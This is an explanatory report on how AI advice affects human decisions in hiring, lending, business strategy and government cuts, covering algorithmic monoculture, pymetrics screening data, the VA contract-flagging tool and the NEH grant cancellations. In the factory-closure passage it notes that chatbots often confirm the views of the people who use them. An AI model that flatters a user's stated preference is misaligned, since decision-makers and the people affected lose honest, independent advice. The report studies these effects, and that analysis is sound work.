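| Accuracy of people alone | 61% | 61% |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 82% | 89% |
| Accuracy of people with the model | 74% | 68% |
| Wrong advice that people accepted | 81% | 65% |
| Right advice that people accepted (calculated) | 86% | 72% |

Participants accepted correct advice only slightly more often than incorrect advice, whichever model they had. They accepted more of the simple model's advice overall, which made them more accurate but also passed on its bias. The simple model was 16 percentage points better at identifying male surgeons than female ones, and the people who used it were also better at identifying the men. Participants who worked alone or with the neural network showed no significant bias on this task.

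Checking a recommendation takes time and effort, and staff have little reason to do it when the tool is usually right. They may also check the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

Staff can also follow recommendations too little because they don't trust the tool enough. Someone who has seen a tool make a mistake trusts it less, even if it still does better than the human alternative. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Experience can add to it, as it seems to have done among Dell'Acqua's recruiters. Staff also notice a tool's conspicuous errors more easily than the many ordinary cases in which it was right and they would have been wrong.

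Staff can be more likely to follow one kind of recommendation than another because of the consequences they face themselves. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they faced more trouble for releasing someone who reoffended than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended. The researchers suggested that a low risk score might protect a judge who wanted to be lenient. Underwriters could face a similar imbalance. An underwriter who overrides a refusal may have to explain her decision to her manager if the borrower defaults, but nobody finds out if she follows a mistaken refusal.

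Staff may override recommendations unequally because of prejudice, but also because they know more about some people than others. An underwriter who grew up near a bakery might know that roadworks caused its dip in sales, and disregard the dip. She would not know about a flood that closed a shop across town, so its owner would not get the same allowance despite deserving it equally.

### Do the usual remedies work?

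Staff who decide before seeing the advice have their own answer to compare it with. In one laboratory study in *Man and machine*, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The advice had far less influence than in the Washington experiment, but the tasks were different, and neither study compared deciding first with seeing the advice first.

This remedy could also make people ignore good advice. Suppose a recruiter who is right 72% of the time uses a tool that is right 85% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. They will disagree on about 35% of applications, and the tool will be right in 69% of those disagreements. If she always keeps her first answer, the tool doesn't improve her accuracy. She would do better to look again at the applications they disagree on. Recording both her first and final answers would also let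 her employer see how often the advice changed her mind.

Wilson and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that explanations can reduce overreliance, particularly on difficult tasks, but that this often depends on the type of explanation. Peng and colleagues suggest that people accepted more of the simple model's mistakes because its choices were easier to understand. Their participants saw no explanations, so this is a guess, but it raises the possibility that a plausible reason makes wrong advice more persuasive. An explanation is most useful when it gives the reader something to check. "Takings fell by 40% in the spring" might prompt an underwriter to ring the bakery owner, while "weak overall credit quality" would not.

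The evidence for training is weak. Participants in the Washington experiment took an implicit association test either before or after choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use such tests in bias training. Participants who took it first showed about 13% more preference for Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. In the comparison with Asian candidates, they showed 12.6% less preference for them in low-status jobs.

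The University of Washington overstated the results when it announced that bias had "dropped 13%". The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The researchers also found no significant interaction between the timing of the test and the AI's advice. The test may therefore have led people to make less stereotypical choices in general without helping them resist a biased tool.

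Telling people how accurate a tool is and letting them practise with it also seems insufficient. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had both, with feedback after every practice decision, but those with the 85% accurate tool were still much less accurate than the tool itself. Training might work better if it taught people which kinds of cases the tool gets wrong, so that they can better judge when to override it.

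Asking for more time is reasonable, but none of these experiments varied time alone. At Jobindex, the candidates recruiters examined most closely formed the most balanced group, and the researchers suspect that heavy workloads explain some of the month-to-month variation. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, however, recruiters worked faster in the second half without becoming less accurate. Extra time also helps only if the file contains something to find, which the bakery's accounts did not.

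Giving staff new information may do more than asking them to review the same file more carefully. In the experiment with AI interview reports described earlier, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, 2025) found that 46% of the candidates shortlisted by recruiters who saw the reports passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted from CVs and an automated CV score. The reports rated skills that candidates had demonstrated in an interview, and recruiters who saw them chose people with weaker CV scores but stronger skills.

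The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1 to 34 percentage points. Two of the four researchers were affiliated with the company that runs the platform. The jobs were junior technical ones, for which CVs are least informative. The interview also took applicants 30 to 40 minutes, and about three-quarters of the people invited did not complete it.

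## When many organisations use the same model

When a recruiter wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can try another firm, where someone with different habits will read her file. If both firms use the same vendor's model, they may make the same mistake. A job seeker alleges something similar, on a much larger scale, in the American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*.

Suppose ten firms screen the same 1,000 suitable applicants. In one case, each firm has a manager who wrongly rejects 20% of them, independently of the other managers. In the other case, all ten firms follow the same model, which wrongly rejects 5%.

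| | Ten independent managers | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections at each firm | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong rejections in total | 2,000 | 500 |
| People wrongly rejected by all ten firms | Almost certainly 0 | 50 |

The model is better for every firm and for the average applicant. But all 500 of its mistakes affect the same 50 people, who don't get an interview anywhere. No firm could discover this from its own records, because they don't show what happened at the other nine.

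### Telling a shared error from bad luck

Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of similar plants. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that its scale matters morally. In their view, an employer who rejects an applicant for a silly reason, such as the colour of her shoelaces, doesn't usually wrong her, because employers have no general duty to applicants to pursue their own aims sensibly. But if the same reason shuts her out of much of the job market, the harm is serious enough to need a justification, and a silly reason can't provide one. The problem can arise even when a model treats applicants of different sexes and races equally. The 50 people in the example might have nothing in common except that the model misjudges them.

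An applicant can be rejected ten times without a shared error being to blame. If ten managers each reject half of all applicants at random, about one applicant in 1,000 will be rejected by all of them. Someone who lacks a necessary qualification will also be rejected by all ten, even if every manager judges her independently and correctly. Researchers can calculate the effect of luck fairly easily, but to account for poor fit they need a separate measure of applicants' ability.

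### How a better model can lead to worse hiring

A shared model can also harm the employers that use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate algorithm and still hire weaker candidates than if both had relied on their own recruiters.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and one candidate is an outstanding woman. The firms choose in random order. Each firm's own recruiter ranks her first 60% of the time, and a vendor's algorithm does so 70% of the time. When she isn't first, she is equally likely to be second or third.

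If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two candidates on the same list. The outstanding candidate is one of them 85% of the time (70% + 15%). If both use their own recruiters, the firm that chooses first hires her 60% of the time. When it misses her, the other firm's recruiter ranks her above the remaining candidate 70% of the time. That adds 28 percentage points (40% × 70%), for a total of 88%, so the benefit of a second independent opinion outweighs the algorithm's extra accuracy.

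A firm that went back to its own recruiter while the other kept the algorithm would cut its chance of hiring her from 42.5% to 40.5%. Both therefore keep the algorithm, even though each would have a 44% chance if both gave it up.

The paradox disappears if the algorithm is good enough, which in this example means ranking her first more than 76% of the time. In its own model of a hiring market, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found a limit to how much welfare is lost and concluded that monoculture did not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. These results concern the total quality of hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan treat harm to people whom every employer rejects as a separate concern.

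### How an average can hide a gap

A vendor that serves many employers has data on all their applicants and may be tempted to test for bias by adding the data together. This can hide large differences between jobs. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Selected from group B | 60% | 30% | 45% |
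| Group B's rate divided by group A's | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The combined ratio of 0.9 passes the four-fifths rule, but the second job's ratio of 0.6 does not. Group B applicants for the second job gain nothing from the first job's higher selection rate.

Pooling can also create a gap between groups that no employer is responsible for. Suppose one job has a 60% acceptance rate for both groups and another has a 20% rate for both. If 80 of 100 people in group A apply for the easier job and the other 20 apply for the harder one, while group B does the reverse, the overall acceptance rates are 52% for group A and 28% for group B, a ratio of 0.54.

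### Four million applications to one vendor

The best evidence on organisations sharing a vendor comes from pymetrics, whose software screened job applicants for large employers. Bommasani and colleagues obtained data on 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

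Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The software recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, this cutoff excluded 41.8% of applicants.

In the pooled results, the software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from White people, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers' own aggregate ratio, which averaged across positions, was 0.84. Both ratios were above the threshold, but Bommasani and colleagues found the problem when they examined each position separately, the approach used in US guidelines.

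| Group | Applications recommended | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

A position counted as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. The 10.6% refers to 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, not to all 1,746 positions. With so many tests, some positions would fail by chance, so the researchers corrected for this. Without the correction, 136 positions would have counted as having adverse impact.

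Fortune (2026) called the racial disparities "stark" and reported that more than a quarter of Black people's applications went to such positions. That share includes every application to those positions, whether or not the software wrongly rejected it. If the software had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed, about 7% of all the applications they made.

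The games didn't give the models anyone's name or address, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. The study doesn't establish why some models still produced large gaps. It also doesn't show that the gaps were illegal or reflected mistakes, because the researchers had no data on how well anyone would have done the job.

Only about 40% of applicants gave their race, so the researchers think they undercounted the people and positions affected. However, the applicants who answered may also differ from those who did not. The four-fifths rule doesn't apply outside the United States, where many of the applicants lived.

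The study also treats "not recommended" as a rejection, although the employers made the final decisions. Earlier research that Bommasani and colleagues cite found that, in smaller applicant pools, recruiters shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time. This was probably rarer at pymetrics's clients, whose positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications. The models are at least four years old and scored games rather than résumés, so the rates may not apply to current screening tools.

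### People rejected for every job

Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether the same people kept failing. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and about 21 of them (4%) received no recommendation from the software.

The figures for four applications are more reliable, because 35,712 people made exactly four. About 10% of them got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, only about 3% would have been rejected all four times. This comparison is rough because some positions rejected more applicants than others. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate and found that, for every number of applications, more people were rejected every time than chance predicted.

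One likely reason is that the models used much of the same information. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. If someone played badly because she was ill, every client she applied to during that time would have received a assessment based on those results. A few of the models, 42 in all, were used for positions at more than one company, which made the overlap complete.

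For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fake applications to 108 large American firms. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. However, Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who decide independently will agree about some of them. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much of the pymetrics pattern came from sharing a vendor.

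In a simulation, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But when the simulation included only jobs that each person might plausibly apply for, people needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of failing every time to below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

In the data, 84% of applicants applied to only one pymetrics position, so most could not have been rejected repeatedly by this vendor. The study can't show what happened when they applied elsewhere.

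### Do language models from different firms make the same mistakes?

Employers could try to avoid monoculture by buying from different vendors. This works only if the vendors' models make different mistakes, and the evidence on language models is discouraging.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike.

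The researchers then had 20 language models from five companies rate résumés. They simulated 20 employers with the same job description, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If all the employers used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. With a variety of models, about 20% got none, compared with 0.3% if employers chose at random. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, since this simulation didn't account for how well applicants fitted it.

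*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models from ten companies. Each model repeatedly chose which of two invented candidates to interview. The study counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other one. The raw models, which have only learned to predict text, excluded 5.6% of candidates. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, the models excluded 17.3%.

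Most of this increase seems to reflect more accurate assessment, because the post-trained models gave more weight to skills, degrees and job titles. Weaker candidates should lose more often when assessment improves. But the models excluded 20.1% of candidates whose graduation dates suggested they were over 45, compared with 14.5% of those who seemed to be under 35, although the two groups' profiles were otherwise the same. Post-training increased the bias against older candidates in eight of the ten models. All ten were fairly small open models tested on short, artificial profiles, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

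Tests of newer and larger models cover subjects other than hiring. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems, more than twice as many as the similarity between pairs of models would predict. In a set of 15 models, errors were almost as closely related between models from different companies as between models from the same company. Seventeen problems is a small number, and a recruiter's judgement is harder to mark than a maths answer, but the result suggests that comparing models two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail together.

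An employer might also ask several models and follow the majority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer and could outvote the ones that were right.

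### Is one shared model easier to repair?

The best argument for a shared model is that people can inspect and correct it. Pymetrics used its software to judge the same 939 applicants many times over, which nobody could ask hundreds of hiring managers to do. The study also found that less than a quarter of the positions with adverse impact on Black applicants accounted for 80% of the affected applications, so repairs would help most there. A vendor could correct those models far more quickly than 156 employers could retrain their recruiters.

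This advantage exists only if someone examines the vendor's decisions. Bommasani and colleagues describe their study as the first independent one to observe a vendor's real decisions across many employers, and worry that its findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. Central control also means that a faulty update can reach every client as quickly as a repair.

Some applicants benefit from shared models too. The number of jobs stays about the same, so when every employer wants the same people, those people get several offers and can choose. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model. Making more applications also helped less. With a shared model, someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find work as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose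 at random. This helps people who don't have time to make 30 applications, but not those the shared model misjudges.

Creel and Hellman proposed using several models of similar quality and picking one at random for each decision. Suppose a vendor has three equally accurate models, and only one of them wrongly rejects an applicant who applies to ten employers. If all ten employers use that model, they all reject her. If each employer's software picks one of the three models at random, the chance that all ten reject her is about 1 in 59,000.

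Random selection makes decisions less consistent, because two people with identical files could get different answers from the same employer. It also can't help an applicant whom all three models misjudge, which seems a real risk with language models. It would help her more if some employers had a person read a sample of the rejected applications without seeing the scores.

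## AI advice on strategy, budgets and staffing

A manager may ask a chatbot for advice before deciding that a company should leave a country or that a council should halve its youth budget. Because such a decision covers a whole market, workforce or programme, there may be no file naming the people it affects, as there is when a bank refuses someone a loan.

### Decisions without an individual case

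The bakery owner at least received a letter with a reason. Suppose her bank had instead stopped lending to small food businesses because a chatbot's market summary made them look like a poor risk. She would have no loan to apply for, so she would receive no decision or reason that she could challenge. Without applicants, the bank would also have no selection rates from which to calculate an impact ratio.

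The people affected by a decision may not appear in the model's input. A market summary might cover default rates and profit margins but not the baker whom a business owner would have hired with a loan.

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency that funds scholarship, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had sorted them partly with ChatGPT. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, ruled for the scholars and organisations that sued. The judge had earlier dismissed their claims about programme closures and staff cuts at the agency, partly because they lacked standing, meaning an injury of their own that a court can address. A writer who lost a $60,000 grant had such an injury, but someone who might have won a grant the following year would struggle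 to show one. The ruling doesn't link AI to the closures, but people harmed by an AI-advised closure could face the same obstacle.

These decisions are also rare. A bank can compare how an underwriter responds to different recommendations because she judges hundreds of loans a year, but a company may close only one site in a decade. Researchers get around this by putting the same question to many managers or many models.

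### Executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, tested nearly 300 managers and executives. Each saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

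*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while the discussion group lowered its forecasts by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than its first, and the discussion group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

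The result on accuracy is weaker than it sounds, because everyone forecast the same share price over the same month. If Nvidia had soared, the extra $5 would have made the ChatGPT group's forecasts more accurate than the other group's. The change in opinion is better evidence, since the researchers assigned the groups at random and the groups moved in opposite directions. But nobody in the experiment both used ChatGPT and talked to colleagues, or did neither, so it can't show how much of the difference came from using the chatbot and how much from not talking to colleagues. Decimals are also a rough measure of confidence, because people might copy them from the screen.

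Tests of the models suggest that the optimism came at least partly from the advice. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' forecasts relied too heavily on recent trends continuing, although individual shares' returns tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic overall, and their ranges were too narrow. The version of ChatGPT the executives used had no live market data, so a current model that can search the news might have given different advice.

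### Fashionable advice for every company

Researchers can compare the advice with a share price, which gives them a correct answer. Most strategic questions have no correct answer, but researchers can still check whether the advice changes when the company's situation does.

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, asked models to choose between two options in seven common business dilemmas. Regardless of the details of the company, the models mostly chose making a product distinctive over selling a cheap standard one, using technology to help workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the researchers ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini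 and Grok. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often left the strong preference in place.

Advice can often be right even when it isn't based on anything about the manager's company. Suppose 60 of 100 firms would do best with a distinctive product and the other 40 with a low price. A chatbot that recommends a distinctive product to all of them is right 60% of the time. But it might persuade a manager at one of the other 40 firms to drop a correct plan to cut prices. The explanation will mention her products and customers, so it will look as if it were written for her. Her competitors may also be getting the same recommendation, and it is hard to make a product distinctive if everyone changes theirs in the same way.

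The experiment doesn't show how often the advice was wrong. It also forced a choice between two options, which a manager rarely does, and ChatGPT sometimes recommended both. The researchers still think language models are useful for suggesting alternatives and finding blind spots, neither of which requires picking the best strategy.

Models also lean towards particular answers on staffing. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether they agreed with opposing statements on six workplace topics, in 12 languages, and collected 43,200 responses. All ten favoured remote work over office work, a four-day week over a five-day one, and AI-assisted hiring over hiring by people alone. The researchers call these preferences rather than biases because there is no agreed standard for which answer is fair. The prompts described no particular employer, so the models might answer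 differently with more facts. Even so, if a personnel director asks a chatbot whether to buy an AI screening tool, it may favour the purchase before it has any information about her firm.

Stock ordering is a simpler business problem because managers can calculate the answer. Suppose a shop buys newspapers for 25p each, sells them for £1 and throws away any left over. It loses 75p in profit for each copy it runs short and 25p for each copy left unsold, so it should order enough to meet demand on 75% of days. People tend to order too few high-margin products like this and too many low-margin ones. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) found that language models repeated this bias. The models also showed more "demand-chasing" than people do, which means ordering more after a busy day even when that day's sales don't help predict the next day's. Models built for efficiency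 could beat more complex ones on some of these problems. The paper recommends prompts with structured rules, but a spreadsheet would be safer for a problem with a known formula.

### When AI improves business decisions

AI can also do better than managers. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's business school ran a business simulation with 344 participants. heise online's *AI as boss* reports that ChatGPT-4o beat the human decision-makers on many measures but did badly when unexpected events occurred. The model made the decisions itself in that experiment. A manager who only received its advice might lose some of the benefit by overriding good recommendations, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, or add to it by noticing a shock the model had missed.

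Evidence from real businesses is mixed. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) reviews a field experiment in Kenya in which Otis and colleagues gave an AI adviser to randomly chosen small-business owners. The adviser made no detectable difference on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well gained from it, while those whose businesses had been struggling did worse. Looking only at the average effect can therefore miss harm to the people who most need good advice.

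A short course may not help people use AI advice well. In an experiment by the consulting firm BCG, people who had half an hour of training on ChatGPT, including its limitations, did worse on a business problem than those without training. McGlauflin (2023) reported that the researchers blamed overconfidence. The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT, but training may have the same effect with newer versions.

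### The Veterans Affairs contracts

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and pays contractors for many of the services they need. In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. DOGE enlisted Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, to help at the VA. He started on 17 March and wrote an AI tool the next day, according to ProPublica (2025), a news organisation that obtained his code. The tool applied the label "munchable" to contracts that the VA could supposedly do without.

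The tool gave a language model the first 10,000 characters (about 2,500 words) of each contract. The model extracted details such as the contract's value, then classified the contract as "munchable" or not. ProPublica found that the two most important questions were whether the contract directly supported patient care and whether VA staff could do the work. The prompts included no explanation of how the VA worked or which contracts the law required.

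The first few pages of a contract often didn't contain enough information for the model to answer. For one contract, the model recorded every detail as "not found" but still flagged it as "munchable", on the assumption that it covered administrative support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The prompt's corrections for earlier mistakes all dealt with the model flagging too few contracts, and apparently none were added for contracts it had wrongly flagged.

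The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia gave VA employees a list with these at the top. He said that the VA cancelled nothing "without human review" and that staff later corrected the wrong values. The VA described several rounds of review by contracting experts and senior staff.

Unlike a recruiter whose software hides rejected candidates, reviewers could see the flagged contracts and look up the rest of the text if they had time. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. Those accounts don't show how much time reviewers had for his list.

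ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, another was for blood-sample analysis for a research project, and a third was for tools to measure and improve nursing care.

The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025) announced 585 cancellations two weeks before Lavingia wrote the tool, so the tool can't be blamed for them. Military Times (2025) reported that officials had planned to cancel around 875 contracts but removed about 300 from the list after another week of review. People had therefore made hasty choices, and reversed some of them, without the tool.

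A rough calculation also gives little sign that the flags had much influence on cancellations. Democratic staff on a Senate committee found 655 cancelled contracts, and the VA has about 76,000 contracts, according to ProPublica. If exactly 24 of the 655 were among the 2,000 flagged contracts, the cancellation rate was 1.2% for flagged contracts and 0.9% for the rest. However, journalists could confirm only 24, and the true number could be far higher. The flagged contracts may also have differed from the rest in ways that made cancellation more or less likely.

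In a letter from the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025), two senators asked the VA's inspector general to identify every contract that Lavingia had flagged and the department had ended. Such a list could show how many of the flags reviewers upheld. To show that the tool caused a cancellation, the VA would also need the reviewers' reasons and evidence of what they would have done without the flag.

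The effects on veterans are even harder to trace. Benjamin Ambrose, a contractor, had fixed errors between VA computer systems that prevented veterans from receiving benefits. He told senators that nobody was left to do this after the contract ended. ProPublica doesn't say whether the AI tool had flagged that contract, and the VA denies that its cancellations harm care or benefits. A veteran affected by such an error would know that a payment was missing, but would have no reason to connect it to a cancelled contract or a list of flagged ones.

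### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, used an algorithm to help it buy homes to resell. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the programme, Zillow Offers. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. The company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter.

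Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Investors who sued the company alleged instead that it had fallen behind its competitors and started "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster. As part of the project, managers allegedly raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, according to the court's summary in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024). The suit was still in dispute in August 2026, when Zillow (2026) was asking the Supreme Court to review the decision to let investors sue as a group.

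An invented example shows how to separate the loss caused by the algorithm from the loss caused by managers. Suppose the algorithm sets an offer of $310,000 for a home that will resell for $300,000. Managers add 7%, so the company pays $331,700 and loses $31,700, ignoring other costs. The algorithm's mistake accounts for $10,000 of the loss and the managers' addition for $21,700. Buying 1,000 such homes instead of 100 would multiply both losses by ten.

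Zillow could do the same calculation with the algorithm's original price, the amount managers added and the resale price of each home. If the original prices were about right on average, the managers' additions would explain most of the losses. If the original prices were already too high, the algorithm would account for more of the losses, but the managers would still be responsible for how much money they risked on an uncertain forecast.

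The home sellers may have done well, since Zillow paid them too much. Employees bore more of the harm, though the algorithm estimated house prices and had no information about staff. The company planned to cut a quarter of its workforce of more than 6,400, or at least 1,600 jobs.

### Would she have closed the same site anyway?

Suppose a manufacturer plans to close either its northern or its southern factory. The chief executive has for months favoured closing the northern one. She describes both to a chatbot, which recommends closing the northern factory, and 300 people lose their jobs.

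A chatbot's answer can be decision support and still have almost no influence on the decision. Suppose an executive asks a chatbot which of two factories to close. There is a 95% chance that she will close the northern factory if the chatbot recommends it, and an 85% chance if the chatbot recommends closing the southern one. The chatbot's influence is then 10 percentage points, and the northern workers would probably lose their jobs either way. Nobody can observe these percentages for a decision she makes only once, which is also a problem for laws that require employers to disclose AI's part in layoffs.

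When a manager and a chatbot agree on which factory to close, their agreement is weak evidence that the choice is right, because chatbots often confirm the views of the people who use them. If she described the northern factory as "struggling" when she asked which one to close, her opinion may have led the chatbot to recommend closing it.

The chatbot could also have mattered without changing her choice of factory. She asked it to pick one of two, so it may not have suggested keeping both open with shorter hours. A confident answer might have persuaded her not to call the northern factory's manager, who knew that a large customer was about to sign a contract. In the Nvidia experiment, executives who talked to colleagues improved their forecasts, and she may have missed a similar benefit. The board might also have approved the closure more readily because the chatbot supplied four tidy pages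 of reasons.

The most useful evidence would be a dated note, written before she opened the chatbot, of what she planned to do, how sure she was and what would change her mind. The chat log would show how she worded the question, so the company could ask it again with the two factories' figures swapped. If the chatbot still chose the northern factory, its advice didn't depend on the figures. The company could also reverse the preference she expressed, to see whether the chatbot simply followed it.

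Those tests examine the advice but don't measure its effect on the executive. Researchers could estimate how much such advice influences executives in general by randomly giving them opposite recommendations about the same two factories, as in the earlier example with underwriters. That still couldn't establish what she would have done otherwise.

The humanities grants show how much the records can matter. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. After the judge ordered a fuller record, the government produced about 3,700 more. Those documents and witness testimony showed that a DOGE employee had pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), without defining the term. ChatGPT's answer was yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. The agency's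 acting chairman, whose name was on the termination letters, had not known that anyone used ChatGPT.

The same records suggest that ChatGPT's answers may have affected the outcome less than they seem to have. The acting chairman asked DOGE to spare any grant whose listed rationale showed that it was unrelated to DEI, and DOGE's two employees refused. About 1,477 grants were on the lists for cancellation, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived. If DOGE intended to cancel nearly everything, ChatGPT mainly supplied reasons for a decision already made. But McMahon found that DOGE selected grants using those reasons, keyword searches and whether the grants dated from the Biden years. The DOGE employee had also used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the agency's staff had not linked to DEI. Comparing how many of these grants survived after a "yes" and after a "no" would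 help show whether the answers made any difference.

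## Why testing misses these harms

The scholars had already lost their money by the time the lawsuit over the humanities grants revealed how DOGE had used ChatGPT. Organisations that want to find such problems sooner have to test their own systems. Many test only how well the model predicts, which leaves out the employee who reads the prediction and the person it is about.

### The model, the decisions and the outcomes

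A lender can test the model alone, the decisions its staff make with it, or what happens to applicants afterwards. Developers usually start by running the model on benchmark data. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that this doesn't show what would happen if a person used the model.

Suppose a lender somehow knows which of 1,000 loan applicants would repay, and compares three ways of deciding:

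| Who decides | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters without the model | 90 | 60 | 85% |
| The model alone | 60 | 40 | 90% |
| Underwriters with the model | 50 | 120 | 83% |

The model passes its test because it is right more often than the underwriters, but the underwriters do worse with it than without it. Of their 150 overrides, 110 are mistakes, mostly refusals of people who would have repaid. The cause might be that the screen lists every applicant's risk factors in red, even for good applicants. Wang and Baiocchi note that a tool can disappoint in a trial because it presents good advice badly.

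The lender may not notice a problem, since it makes fewer bad loans than before. The applicants are worse off than the fall in accuracy suggests. Suppose 40 of the 60 people wrongly refused under the old procedure got a similar loan elsewhere, but only 30 of the 120 wrongly refused under the new one do, because other lenders have since bought the same software with the same screen. The number of sound applicants left without a loan then rises from 20 to 90, although accuracy falls by only two percentage points.

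To tell the model's errors from the underwriters' errors, the lender has to record the model's recommendation and the underwriter's decision separately. It would learn more if it also recorded what each underwriter thought before seeing the recommendation. Storing these records costs almost nothing, though writing down the first opinion takes a few minutes per file. But managers could use the log to punish people who override the model, which would teach staff to follow it even when it is wrong.

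### Hiding the advice at random

A log can't show what an underwriter would have decided if she had never seen the recommendation. The lender can find out by hiding the recommendation in a random share of cases. The software still calculates and stores it, so the lender can compare similar cases with and without the advice.

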